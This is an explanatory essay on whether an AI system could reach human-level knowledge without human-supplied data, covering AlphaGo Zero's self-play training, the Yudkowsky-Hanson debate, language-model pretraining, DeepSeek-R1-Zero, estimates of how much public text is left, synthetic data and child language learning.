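# Whether an AI system could reach human-level knowledge without human input

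## What would count as human-level knowledge without human input?

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, programs acquire abilities from data or experience instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote out in full. Systems differ in how much of that data or experience comes from people, and AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4 are near opposite extremes. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go from its rules and from games against itself, and became stronger than any human player. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, learned from a very large body of human writing. It can discuss subjects as varied as contract law, enzymes and the Thirty Years' War, whereas AlphaGo Zero can only play Go.

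Nobody has yet built a system that has GPT-4's breadth and learned as independently as AlphaGo Zero. The most ambitious version of the idea is a machine that starts blank, with no human examples, and reaches epistemic parity with humanity, meaning that it knows about as much as humans do, over as wide a range of subjects and as usefully. Whether this is possible depends a good deal on what counts as "human input" and as knowing "as much as humans", and people who disagree about the answer often understand the question differently.

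### How the two systems learn

Both systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The parameters start out random, and training changes them in small steps to improve the network's output by some measure. The choice of measure separates a Go program from a language model.

A language model begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that does come next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is zero if *p* is 1, about 0.7 if *p* is one half, and about 4.6 if *p* is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters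 to lower the average penalty. Nobody enters facts by hand, but a model that has to continue "the capital of France is" does better if its parameters somehow encode the answer. The same is true of chemical formulas, legal phrases and the usual ways of consoling a friend. Pretraining can therefore pick up whatever people wrote down often enough, including their errors.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. This does not require text to copy. In self-play, the system also produces its own opponents, problems or data. For example, a Go network that plays both sides of the board always has an opponent as strong as itself, even as it improves.

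This only works if there is a way to tell good results from bad ones. The scoring rules do this in Go, a proof checker can do it in mathematics, and tests can do it for code. Such a procedure is called a verifier, and reliable verifiers that are easy to run exist for only a small part of what GPT-4 covers. No program can certify that a letter of condolence is tactful, and no one can yet calculate from first principles, in general, whether a new drug is toxic.

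Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The unit matters because self-play uses computation to replace existing data. AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own training data by playing games against itself, whereas a language model is trained on text that already exists.

### What people put in

Human input, in the widest sense, is anything people contribute to a system's learning. It comes in layers, which one can rank by how hard they are to remove. A layer is hard to remove if nothing capable of learning would be left without it, regardless of how much knowledge would be lost.

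Recorded text is the easiest human input to remove, since a developer can leave it out. Demonstrations (expert games, a video of someone folding a shirt), labels (a tag that identifies the animal in a photograph) and preferences (a person's verdict on which of two answers is better) come next. These four kinds of input make up human-supplied data, and AlphaGo Zero used none of them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program had no handcrafted features and no pretraining on expert games "or anything else human", yet reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play.

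Tasks and rewards are harder to do without. DeepMind decided that AlphaGo Zero should play Go and that winning should count as success. A designer can let a system find its own tasks, for instance by rewarding it whenever it meets something it failed to predict, but the designer has still written the rule for that reward. Rules and simulators are even harder to do without. AlphaGo Zero could practise in a perfect simulator because the rules of Go define the whole game. Nobody has a perfect simulator of a hospital or a coral reef, so a system learning about them needs either an approximate simulator that people wrote, or sensors and some means of acting.

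No one has built or could build an AI system with literally no human input, because people must at least supply the learning algorithm and the hardware. AlphaGo Zero, for example, depended on Google's specialised chips and on a network design that researchers had already published.

Humans would also fail an equivalent of the literal test, because no child designs its own brain. In a published debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson counts the design of cells, bodies and minds as part of the heritage that people receive from the past (Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Yudkowsky argues in the same book that this part of the inheritance is small. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he takes at least 90 per cent of it to be junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain. Biologists might dispute the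 percentage, but the comparison suggests that it is fair to treat the algorithm and the chips as roughly the machine's equivalent of a child's genome. A machine that started with only those would have started blank in any sense that matters here.

The interesting case is therefore the one without human-supplied data. Tasks, rewards, rules and simulators are intermediate cases, to be judged by how much knowledge they contain compared with how much the learner gains from them. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet learners have used them to work out strategy that had taken people centuries to develop. A simulator of a living cell that was good enough to learn biology from would already contain most of cell biology, so a system trained in it would owe nearly all its knowledge to biologists, even if it never saw a textbook. A reward for winning a game carries little knowledge, but a reward that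 requires a person to grade every answer amounts to a stream of human-supplied labels.

### Three standards of parity

Even if the question of input is settled, "human-level knowledge" could mean that a machine knows the same facts as humans, has as much knowledge that is equally useful, or can find out as much.

The same-facts standard is the most severe. Human knowledge includes the dates of battles, the plots of novels, the offside rule and the irregular verbs of French. These could all have been otherwise, so reasoning alone cannot produce them. A commenter on the copy of Yudkowsky's post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the argument about AI takes place, gave the example of China. People who have never been there know facts about the country only from other people, whereas in Go everything is available from the board and the moves. The commenter concluded that any general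 AI would have to take most of what it knows from human testimony. This is right about battles, where often only the written record survives, but less clearly right about China's rivers, which a machine with a satellite could map for itself.

The equal-use standard requires a system's knowledge to be as useful as ours, but not to contain the same facts. A population of machines with its own mathematics, names for the elements and methods of treating machine faults would fail a school history exam, yet it might predict and control its surroundings as well as we do ours. AlphaGo Zero meets this standard in Go, where it wins without having learned what the traditional corner sequences are called or who first played them. The standard's weakness is that it leaves unclear who must be able to use the knowledge. A system that had never encountered a human language could not answer a question in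 one, so its knowledge might be very useful to itself but useless to us until somebody found a way to translate it.

The third standard is the ability to acquire knowledge, rather than the amount already held. A newborn knows very little but can learn a great deal, and a machine might likewise be able to find out as much as humanity has, given access to the world and enough time. In 2011, Hanson imagined a group of humans who were given improved brains and put in a forest, isolated from everyone else. Hanson expected ordinary humanity to outcompete them because of its far larger base of culture. The forest group would meet the ability standard on arrival but might not meet the equal-use standard for a thousand years. A claim that a machine "could" reach human-level knowledge is therefore hard to assess without a time limit.

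### A forecasting question as a definition

One attempt to define this in terms a judge could apply is *GPT-Zero*, a question on Manifold, a prediction market where users bet play money. Traders bet on whether anyone will, by 2030, develop an AI with a massive GPT-like knowledge base that it taught itself, and at one point they put the chance at 33 per cent. The market resolves YES if someone develops an AI that learns information and skills similar to GPT-4's in scale, topics and usefulness, and does so by experimenting, observing, deducing and the like, "rather than by mimicking humans". It resolves NO if nobody has revealed such a system by the start of 2030.

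This working definition is useful partly because it compares a system with GPT-4, a fixed target that is much lower than the sum of human knowledge. The criteria also rule out a way of learning rather than a list of inputs, so developers may supply the algorithm, the hardware, a task, a reward and even a simulator. But the criteria mix two standards of parity. "Similar usefulness" fits the equal-use standard, while "similar topics" partly restores the same-facts standard, because GPT-4's topics include French kings and football. The outcome could depend on how strictly a judge reads "similar".

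The answer depends mostly on what counts as "mimicking", which is unclear in two borderline cases. In the first, a developer trains a new model entirely on text produced by an older language model, a practice known as distillation. The new model should not count, because the older model learned by imitating people and so passes on facts that people discovered. Read literally, the new model mimics only a machine, but "taught itself" in the question's title gives a judge some grounds for excluding it. In the second case, the older model made its discoveries by experiment, and neither it nor any model it was derived from used human text. It would then be odd to disqualify the new model, because distillation would only transfer what a machine had discovered. The sensible rule is to trace the knowledge back to the person or machine that first obtained it, although the criteria do not spell this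 out.

In the second case, a robot watches people. The criteria allow this because a machine that could never observe people could not learn anything about them, so a total ban would make the same-facts standard impossible to meet by definition. A robot in a kitchen might see an egg fall and learn that eggs break, or notice that the cook is irritable before lunch and learn something about cooks. It copies no one in either example. But if it reproduces the cook's way of separating an egg, it has taken over a technique that people worked out, even if the cook did not intend to demonstrate it. Speech poses a bigger problem, because a robot that listened to conversations for years and learned to predict the next word would have gone through pretraining on audio. Whether the learner studies people as part of the world or takes from them conclusions they had already reached matters more than which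 sensor it uses or whether people are present. In practice, a robot in a kitchen would constantly do both, and a judge would have to decide how much copying to allow.

The person who wrote the question expects the answer to be yes eventually, reasoning that there is plenty of room for better algorithms and that developers will look for them once they have exhausted human content. The main doubt in *GPT-Zero* is that reusing what people have written may always be cheaper than rediscovering it.

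### The dispute behind the question

The idea for the market came from *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong review that graded the predictions the two men had made in their debate. They had argued on a shared blog in late 2008, and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, about whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks, which they called "foom". Their argument rested on a disagreement about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mostly content, the accumulated facts, routines and strategies, while Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, the general design by which a mind learns.

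In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues were entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that modified itself but eventually stopped finding improvements. Hanson thought Lenat had drawn a reasonable lesson from it: "architecture is overrated; AIs learn slowly now mainly because they know so little". Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge at all. He suggested replacing its English words with random symbols to see what it could still do. Someone could train a chimpanzee to hold up signs saying that Paris is the capital of France, but could not explain that fact to it. On this view, adding content does not help a mind that lacks the machinery to absorb it.

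By 2011 Hanson was comparing an AI in a basement box that has to "rediscover the entire world" to a better-planned city in an empty desert. New York is powerful because of the people and specific activities in it, he argued, and the new city would attract few of them. The AI would likewise stay far behind unless it had an almost inconceivable advantage at learning. Yudkowsky again answered with chimpanzees, which have nearly the same brain areas as humans and plenty of skills of their own, but don't do better than humans in any branch of science. He added that human architecture had cut the time needed to generate new content from millions of years to hours, and he saw no reason why a further change should not cut it again.

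The chimpanzee argument is less decisive than it looks. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Yudkowsky's 2017 post, summarised evidence from Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* that three-year-old children score slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests, and beat them only at social learning. McCluskey thought this favoured Hanson, since it makes culture the source of the human advantage. But a talent for learning from others is itself a feature of the brain's design, so the evidence can also support Yudkowsky. It doesn't show what a superbly designed learner with nobody to learn from would achieve.

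Yudkowsky also did not champion learning without human input. The starkest statement of that idea in the debate comes from Hanson, who in 2008 described Yudkowsky's imagined AI as one that "reinvents everything from scratch using only its architecture and raw data". Yudkowsky replied, "I don't think this represents my views even poorly." In 2011 he pictured an AI that "just sucked all that content that it was interested in off the Internet". He claimed that the right architecture makes human content easy to replace or surpass. The debate never separately addressed whether a machine could reach human-level knowledge with no access to that content.

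When AlphaGo Zero reopened the argument, Yudkowsky wrote that the program had discarded all human Go knowledge and played better as a result, and that this bore out his old remark that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". He granted that Go is a closed system, in which a player can learn everything without outside information, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He also anticipated the reply that the real world contains many "empirical bits" that humans gathered over centuries and that a machine could not gather quickly however fast it thought. He considered this an assumption on which much depends, and asked those who rely on it to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

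AlphaGo Zero did not much change Hanson's view. He had always accepted that simple tools can do superhuman work on particular problems, as sorting routines and linear regression do, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He doubted that a handful of these tools would ever cover a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he might change his mind if he saw large single innovations that make a big difference to a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

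The 2023 review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* listed Yudkowsky's claim that human content is unimportant compared to the right architecture among the predictions that are hard to call. It counted AlphaGo Zero in his favor. It counted the later programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 against him because both had needed human data to start, though this is doubtful for Dota 2, since OpenAI trained that system by self-play. The review gave much more weight to GPT-4 and its relatives, the most general systems of the time, which developers had trained on a significant fraction of all human writing. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credited 18 people for the section on data, more than for the section on architecture. The review concluded that Hanson gains a fraction of a point if language models matter more for future general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does, and that otherwise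 perhaps Yudkowsky does. That caution seems right, because GPT-4's success shows that human text was the quickest route to broad knowledge but doesn't show that it is the only one.

Readers objected to the review for different reasons. One would have conceded the point to Hanson outright, because the systems behind the current excitement rely so heavily on imitating human experts and, except for game programs, mostly do not produce new knowledge. Another thought the review was too kind to Hanson, who had admired Cyc, a system in which people enter knowledge piece by piece, and had hardly predicted a simple network that learns from the Internet. A third rejected the premise that language models are on the way to general intelligence at all. If they are not, their need for human text is little evidence of what a general intelligence would need.

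## How much do current systems depend on human-supplied data?

Language models still get nearly all of their breadth from human writing. They also need smaller amounts of other human input later in training, and developers have begun to replace some of that with other models' output. DeepSeek-V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, is a convenient example because anyone can download it and the company has published a long account of its training.

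### What people supply at each stage

Pretraining uses by far the most human-supplied data. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version of the model was trained on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller on 32 trillion. The tokens come from web pages, computer code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers, most of which people wrote for each other. The developers also added text in more languages to capture "long-tail knowledge across different cultures", meaning facts that few documents mention. A model does not retain everything in its training data. After pretraining, the larger version answered 55.2 per cent of a set of short factual questions correctly and the smaller one 30.1 per cent, although they were trained on almost the same amount of data.

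A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Developers therefore train it further on demonstrations, which are example requests paired with good responses. DeepSeek did this separately for mathematics, coding and other areas, producing a set of specialist models.

Each specialist then went through reinforcement learning on problems from its own field. For tasks without a verifier, such as writing an essay, developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. DeepSeek dropped this method for V4 and instead assembled tasks with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and had the model itself grade the answers. DeepSeek reports that this took only a small set of human annotations. The standards for a good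 essay still came from people, through the rubrics and the model's training text.

Finally, DeepSeek merged the specialists by distillation. A single model wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the specialists gave to each token.

To train a model for work that takes many steps, such as repairing a program or filling in a tax return, developers also need practice environments where the model can act and software can check the result. People have to design these environments and decide what counts as success.

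The later stages of training use far less data than pretraining, but the data is expensive. Palazzolo's *Where Reinforcement Learning is Going* reports that researchers turned to reinforcement learning after older training methods began to bring smaller improvements, and that it typically involves human experts who give feedback on a model's output. *Feeding the machine*, a press feature online by December 2025, attributes most recent improvements to smaller datasets made to order by experts in fields such as programming and finance. There are no good statistics on the cost, but rough estimates from investors and industry insiders put it at over $10 billion for the year, nearly all of it spent by about five companies. The news aggregator AllMind repeats a report that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on practice environments. These figures show only the rough scale of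 the spending, but laboratories would presumably not pay experts for this data if machines could supply an equivalent.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, shows how much human data a developer can leave out after pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers took DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and trained it with reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. They suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because people who write out a solution often omit how they checked and reconsidered it.

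For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer a reward *r* for reaching the right result and for setting it out in the required format. The training method then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training made the tokens in answers with a positive *A* more likely and those in answers with a negative *A* less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the right answers get an *A* of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The model is trained only on its own attempts and their scores, without being shown how to solve the problem.

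This was enough to raise R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human entrant. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. For a later version, the developers first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. That version scored 71.7 for following instructions, up from 46.6, but its AIME score was lower, at 59.0 per cent. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. Whatever the cause, R1-Zero's ability in mathematics clearly did not come from demonstrations.

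People did supply the problems. DeepSeek's collection had about 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 15,000 logic puzzles (some of them computer-generated) and 8,000 bugs from real software projects. DeepSeek marked mathematics and science answers by comparing them with stored ones, and left out proofs because they were hard to check. R1-Zero therefore practised mostly on problems that someone had already solved, and the same marking method could not have shown whether it had solved an open problem.

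The base model is an even larger human contribution. If all 16 answers to a problem are equally wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. DeepSeek-V3-Base started at 15.6 per cent on the AIME. At that rate, a group of 16 would contain at least one right answer about 93 per cent of the time if every problem were equally hard. A network with random parameters would pick tokens at random from a vocabulary of about 128,000. It would produce any particular sequence of three tokens about once in 2 × 10¹⁵ attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward. DeepSeek similarly explains that the pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code that the base model could already produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve.

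Other researchers have repeated the recipe on a range of base models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports large gains in accuracy and lists the base model's inherent abilities among the factors that determine how advanced reasoning emerges. It concludes that the training improves the model rather than only reordering answers it could already give. Researchers dispute this point, but the dispute has little bearing on how much these systems depend on human data, because in either case the starting point is a model already trained on a large amount of human text.

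R1-Zero's behaviour shows what it inherited from its pretraining data. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, which DeepSeek traces to the languages of that data. During training it also suddenly began to write "wait" much more often as it went back over its steps, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". The reinforcement learning included no demonstrations of this, but the word and presumably the habit were in the pretraining text.

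There is also little sign that practice on problems adds factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, another test of short factual questions, R1-Zero scored 30.3 per cent. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which went through several more rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 30.1.

### How much human text is left?

If pretraining supplies the facts, the amount of human writing may limit how far the current method can go. In the best-known estimate, the research organisation Epoch AI puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It also gives an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032 for when a single training run will use the whole stock.

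The 2024 revision of Epoch's paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Google's index contains 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper gives each quantity a probability distribution instead of a single value, and its median estimate is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion.

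They then made two corrections. Experiments with filtered web data suggested that only 10 to 40 per cent of the deduplicated text is worth training on. But a model can benefit from reading the same text several times, which they treated as multiplying the stock by up to five. The two corrections roughly cancel out, so the final estimate of 300 trillion tokens is close to the raw one, though it includes repeats. On the same assumptions, about 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct text are worth training on.

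Villalobos and colleagues estimated future demand for training text by averaging two projections. One extends the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from the amount of computation developers will probably be able to afford. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens needs *C* = 6*ND* FLOP. The most efficient use of a given amount of computation is about 20 tokens per parameter, or *N* = *D*/20. Combining the two equations gives *D* = √(20*C*/6). A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would therefore use about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the entire stock, and the median date for this is 2028. The date is earlier if developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, as many do. With five times the efficient number of tokens per parameter, it is 2027.

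The estimate has already changed a great deal once. In 2022 Epoch put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it all by 2024. DeepSeek-V4's training set is more than three times that size. Epoch raised its estimate after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated books and papers, and that repeating data does little harm. When the revision came out, Epoch expected public text to run out in two to eight years (Fortune, 2024). Epoch does not seem to have revised the number since, and its page still carried the 2024 text in May 2026.

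It is not clear whether the supply of human data already limits training. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton claim that human data is reaching its limit, and papers with titles such as *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) suggest that others expect a shortage. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor in 2024 that the data on the internet was growing by about 7 per cent a year and the data used in training by 200 per cent, which cannot go on for long. DeepSeek's pretraining sets, however, grew by a factor of only 2.2, from 14.8 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 33 trillion about eighteen months later. Growth at Epoch's historical rate would have been by a factor of about 3.7. The slower growth might reflect a shortage of good text, but it might equally reflect a shortage of chips or a decision to spend more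 on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are also only about a tenth of Epoch's central estimate of the text available. The companies with the largest models often do not publish the size of their training sets, so they could be closer to the limit without outsiders knowing.

Progress would not stop as soon as the stock ran out. Developers could keep training larger models on the same data, which Epoch thinks could bring gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in computation before levelling off. They could also try to use private messages and social media posts. This would gravely violate the writers' privacy, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They expect other sources of data to fill the gap, and say that models will probably need to learn from interacting with the world at some point if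 they are to surpass human knowledge of it.

### Human knowledge at second hand

One of those other sources is text written by models, which is cheap and plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing full-time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

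Recent open models vary widely in how much synthetic data they are pretrained on. DeepSeek did not deliberately include any for DeepSeek-V3-Base, but noticed that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Arcee AI deliberately used synthetic data for Trinity Large, a model from early 2026. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a collection of 20 trillion, and the data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens as part of the work. If all of these went into the collection, they made up about two-fifths of it.

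Most of Trinity's synthetic text is rewritten web pages. The supplier selected good pages and had a model turn them into questions and answers, make their tone more instructive, or condense them. The model produced the new wording, but the facts come from the original author, except for any that the model added from its own training data or got wrong. The text therefore depends indirectly on human data, and removing every human-written sentence from the training set would not reduce that dependence.

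*It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an entirely synthetic dataset meant to cover a small model's whole training. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH could answer questions without further training. When the same model was pretrained on ordinary web data instead, it gave no valid answers, and even after further training it scored more than ten percentage points lower. This is good evidence that the form of the text matters a great deal. But SYNTH is based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles, so people had already discovered, checked and organised its subject matter.

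Developers make the same substitution with human judgments. For DeepSeek-R1, they needed 66,000 pairs of answers, each with a verdict on which answer was more helpful. They had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times and kept the pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek-V3 could do this only because its training had given it some idea of what people find helpful. These verdicts therefore count as human under the rule of tracing knowledge to its first source.

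The rule gives a different result when something other than a model checks the output. If a model writes a program, running it shows whether it works, and that information need not have been in anyone's text. Villalobos and colleagues find synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where checking is easy, but think it unclear whether the benefit will extend to ordinary language. Without such checks, training on machine-written text can lead to model collapse, in which successive models lose variety and accuracy. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced text out of V4's web data to reduce that risk.

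### What a child manages with

Children learn to talk from far less language than any of these models. The standard figures come from BabyLM, a yearly competition in which researchers train language models on a childlike amount of text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the competition started in 2023 and usually sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) explains that the upper limit was chosen because children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023), an entrant's paper, cites a range of 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, a child would encounter 26 to 91 million words in 13 years, which is below the upper limit.

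DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At 0.8 words per token, that is about 26 trillion words, or roughly 260,000 times as many as a person encounters in childhood. For Trinity Large, the ratio is about 136,000. Both ratios are rough because the conversion is for English, and the training sets also contain code and many other languages.

Some of this gap exists because current training uses data inefficiently. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning entries in the first competition outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The competition mainly tests grammar and general language skills, though. A model can learn grammar from a modest sample because every sentence uses it, but the date of a particular treaty may appear in only one document in a million. Models need much of the extra text to learn about subjects a thirteen-year-old knows very little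 about, such as contract law and enzyme chemistry, and better algorithms can't extract facts from text that doesn't contain them.

The word count also leaves out most of what a child takes in. Epoch treats one second of video as equivalent to about 30 tokens. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day sees about 200 million seconds of the world in thirteen years, or about 6 billion tokens. Adding these to the words reduces the ratio for DeepSeek-V4 from about 260,000 to about 5,000. Even this may understate the child's input, since 30 tokens can hardly capture everything in a second of sight, and the estimate omits touch and hearing. But the extra input does not obviously explain the difference. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* notes that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although sight is associated with learning it faster.

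Children can also push a cup off the table to see if it breaks, or ask what a word means, whereas a model in pretraining has no control over what data comes next. They start with a brain shaped by evolution, too. Even if Yudkowsky is right that this inheritance is small in bytes, it may include a much better way of learning than any in current use. Finally, adults teach children by naming what they are looking at, simplifying sentences and correcting mistakes, so a word spoken to a child is probably worth more than a word taken at random from the web.

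A child is a poor example of learning without human input, since all of the 100 million words a child learns from came from other people. But the comparison does suggest that a learner can do well with a tiny fraction of the text that models now use, if it has other ways of finding things out.

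## How did game programs learn without human examples?

AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go with a method simple enough to explain using a single position. DeepMind reused much of that method in later programs.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from one position

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) describes a single neural network with two outputs, neither of which is useful before training. One is a probability *p* for each of 362 possible moves (the 361 points on the board, and passing). The other is a value *v* between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is.

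To choose a move, AlphaGo Zero combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, a way of looking ahead that spends more effort on promising moves. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates the average value *Q* of every move on the way there. At each step, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

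*Q* + *kP*√*T* / (1 + *N*)

Here *P* is the probability the network gave the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, *T* is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and *k* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried.

Take an invented position with only three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and puts the position's value at 0.1, a slight advantage. Suppose that the positions the search reaches through A always turn out slightly bad, at −0.2, and those it reaches through B turn out good, at 0.5. If *k* is 1, then after nine simulations the search has tried A twice, B seven times and C not at all. The scores for the tenth are:

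- A: −0.2 + 0.6 × 3/3 = 0.40
- B: 0.5 + 0.3 × 3/8 = 0.61
- C: 0 + 0.1 × 3/1 = 0.30

The search therefore tries B again, which makes the counts 2, 8 and 0. Dividing by ten gives the search probabilities π, which are 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C. The network preferred A, but looking ahead showed that B is better. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move instead of ten. A search that long would also try C, because the bonus for a neglected move keeps growing.

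AlphaGo Zero played both sides of the game in this way until it ended. The rules then gave the result *z*, which is 1 for a position whose player went on to win and −1 for one whose player lost. Training adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the winner. The second is lowest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third, where λ is a small constant, discourages large parameters and can be ignored here. If the player in the example won, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and the second is −(0.2 log 0.6 + 0.8 log 0.3) = 1.07, so the total is 1.88. If training moves the probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 and the value to 0.3, the total falls to 0.49 + 0.74 = 1.23. The next search starts from these better guesses, so it can produce better targets.

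The second term has the same form as the penalty in pretraining, except that the target is the moves AlphaGo Zero's own search preferred, not something a person wrote. In effect, the program imitated a slightly stronger version of itself. The rules of Go determined who won each game, regardless of what the network predicted. Without that check, the program could easily have imitated itself without improving. Early in training, the network's estimates were presumably useful only near the end of a game, where the search could reach finished positions. They must then have improved for progressively earlier positions, back to the opening.

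After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far, and replaced that network only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. To keep the games varied, the program added random noise to the move probabilities and chose the first 30 moves of each game partly by chance.

### What the two runs achieved

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice. In the shorter run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had learned partly from expert human games and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. After 72 hours AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, under the same conditions as the match against Lee Sedol.

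In the longer run, a network twice as deep played 29 million games over about 40 days. It reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75 per cent chance of winning. The World Economic Forum (2017) put the best human player, Ke Jie, at about 3,700. The network also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

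To find out what human examples would have added, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. It predicted professional moves more accurately than the self-taught network from the three-day run (54.3 per cent against 49.0), but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), took the result to suggest that programs based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise.

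That comparison is a little unfair as a test of human data, because the network that copied people had no chance to improve by self-play afterwards. AlphaGo Master learned from human games first and then from self-play, using the same method as AlphaGo Zero, and it still lost their match. However, Master also used handcrafted features that AlphaGo Zero did not, so the match can't show whether learning from human games made it weaker. The results do show that human examples were unnecessary in Go. By the developers' account, learning without them took only a few hours longer.

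AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours it played like a beginner, capturing stones wherever it could, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It found corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. But it learned in a different order than people usually do. It learned the ladder, a long capturing sequence that people learn almost at the start, much later in its training.

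### One method for several games

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes it as the first program that was both general and strong, since earlier chess and shogi programs had relied on methods specific to each game. AlphaGo Zero had used the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference to the game. AlphaZero did not use this knowledge, but it was still slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero.

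*truth from zero* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero had learned to judge positions well enough to beat Stockfish while examining almost 900 times fewer of them each second.

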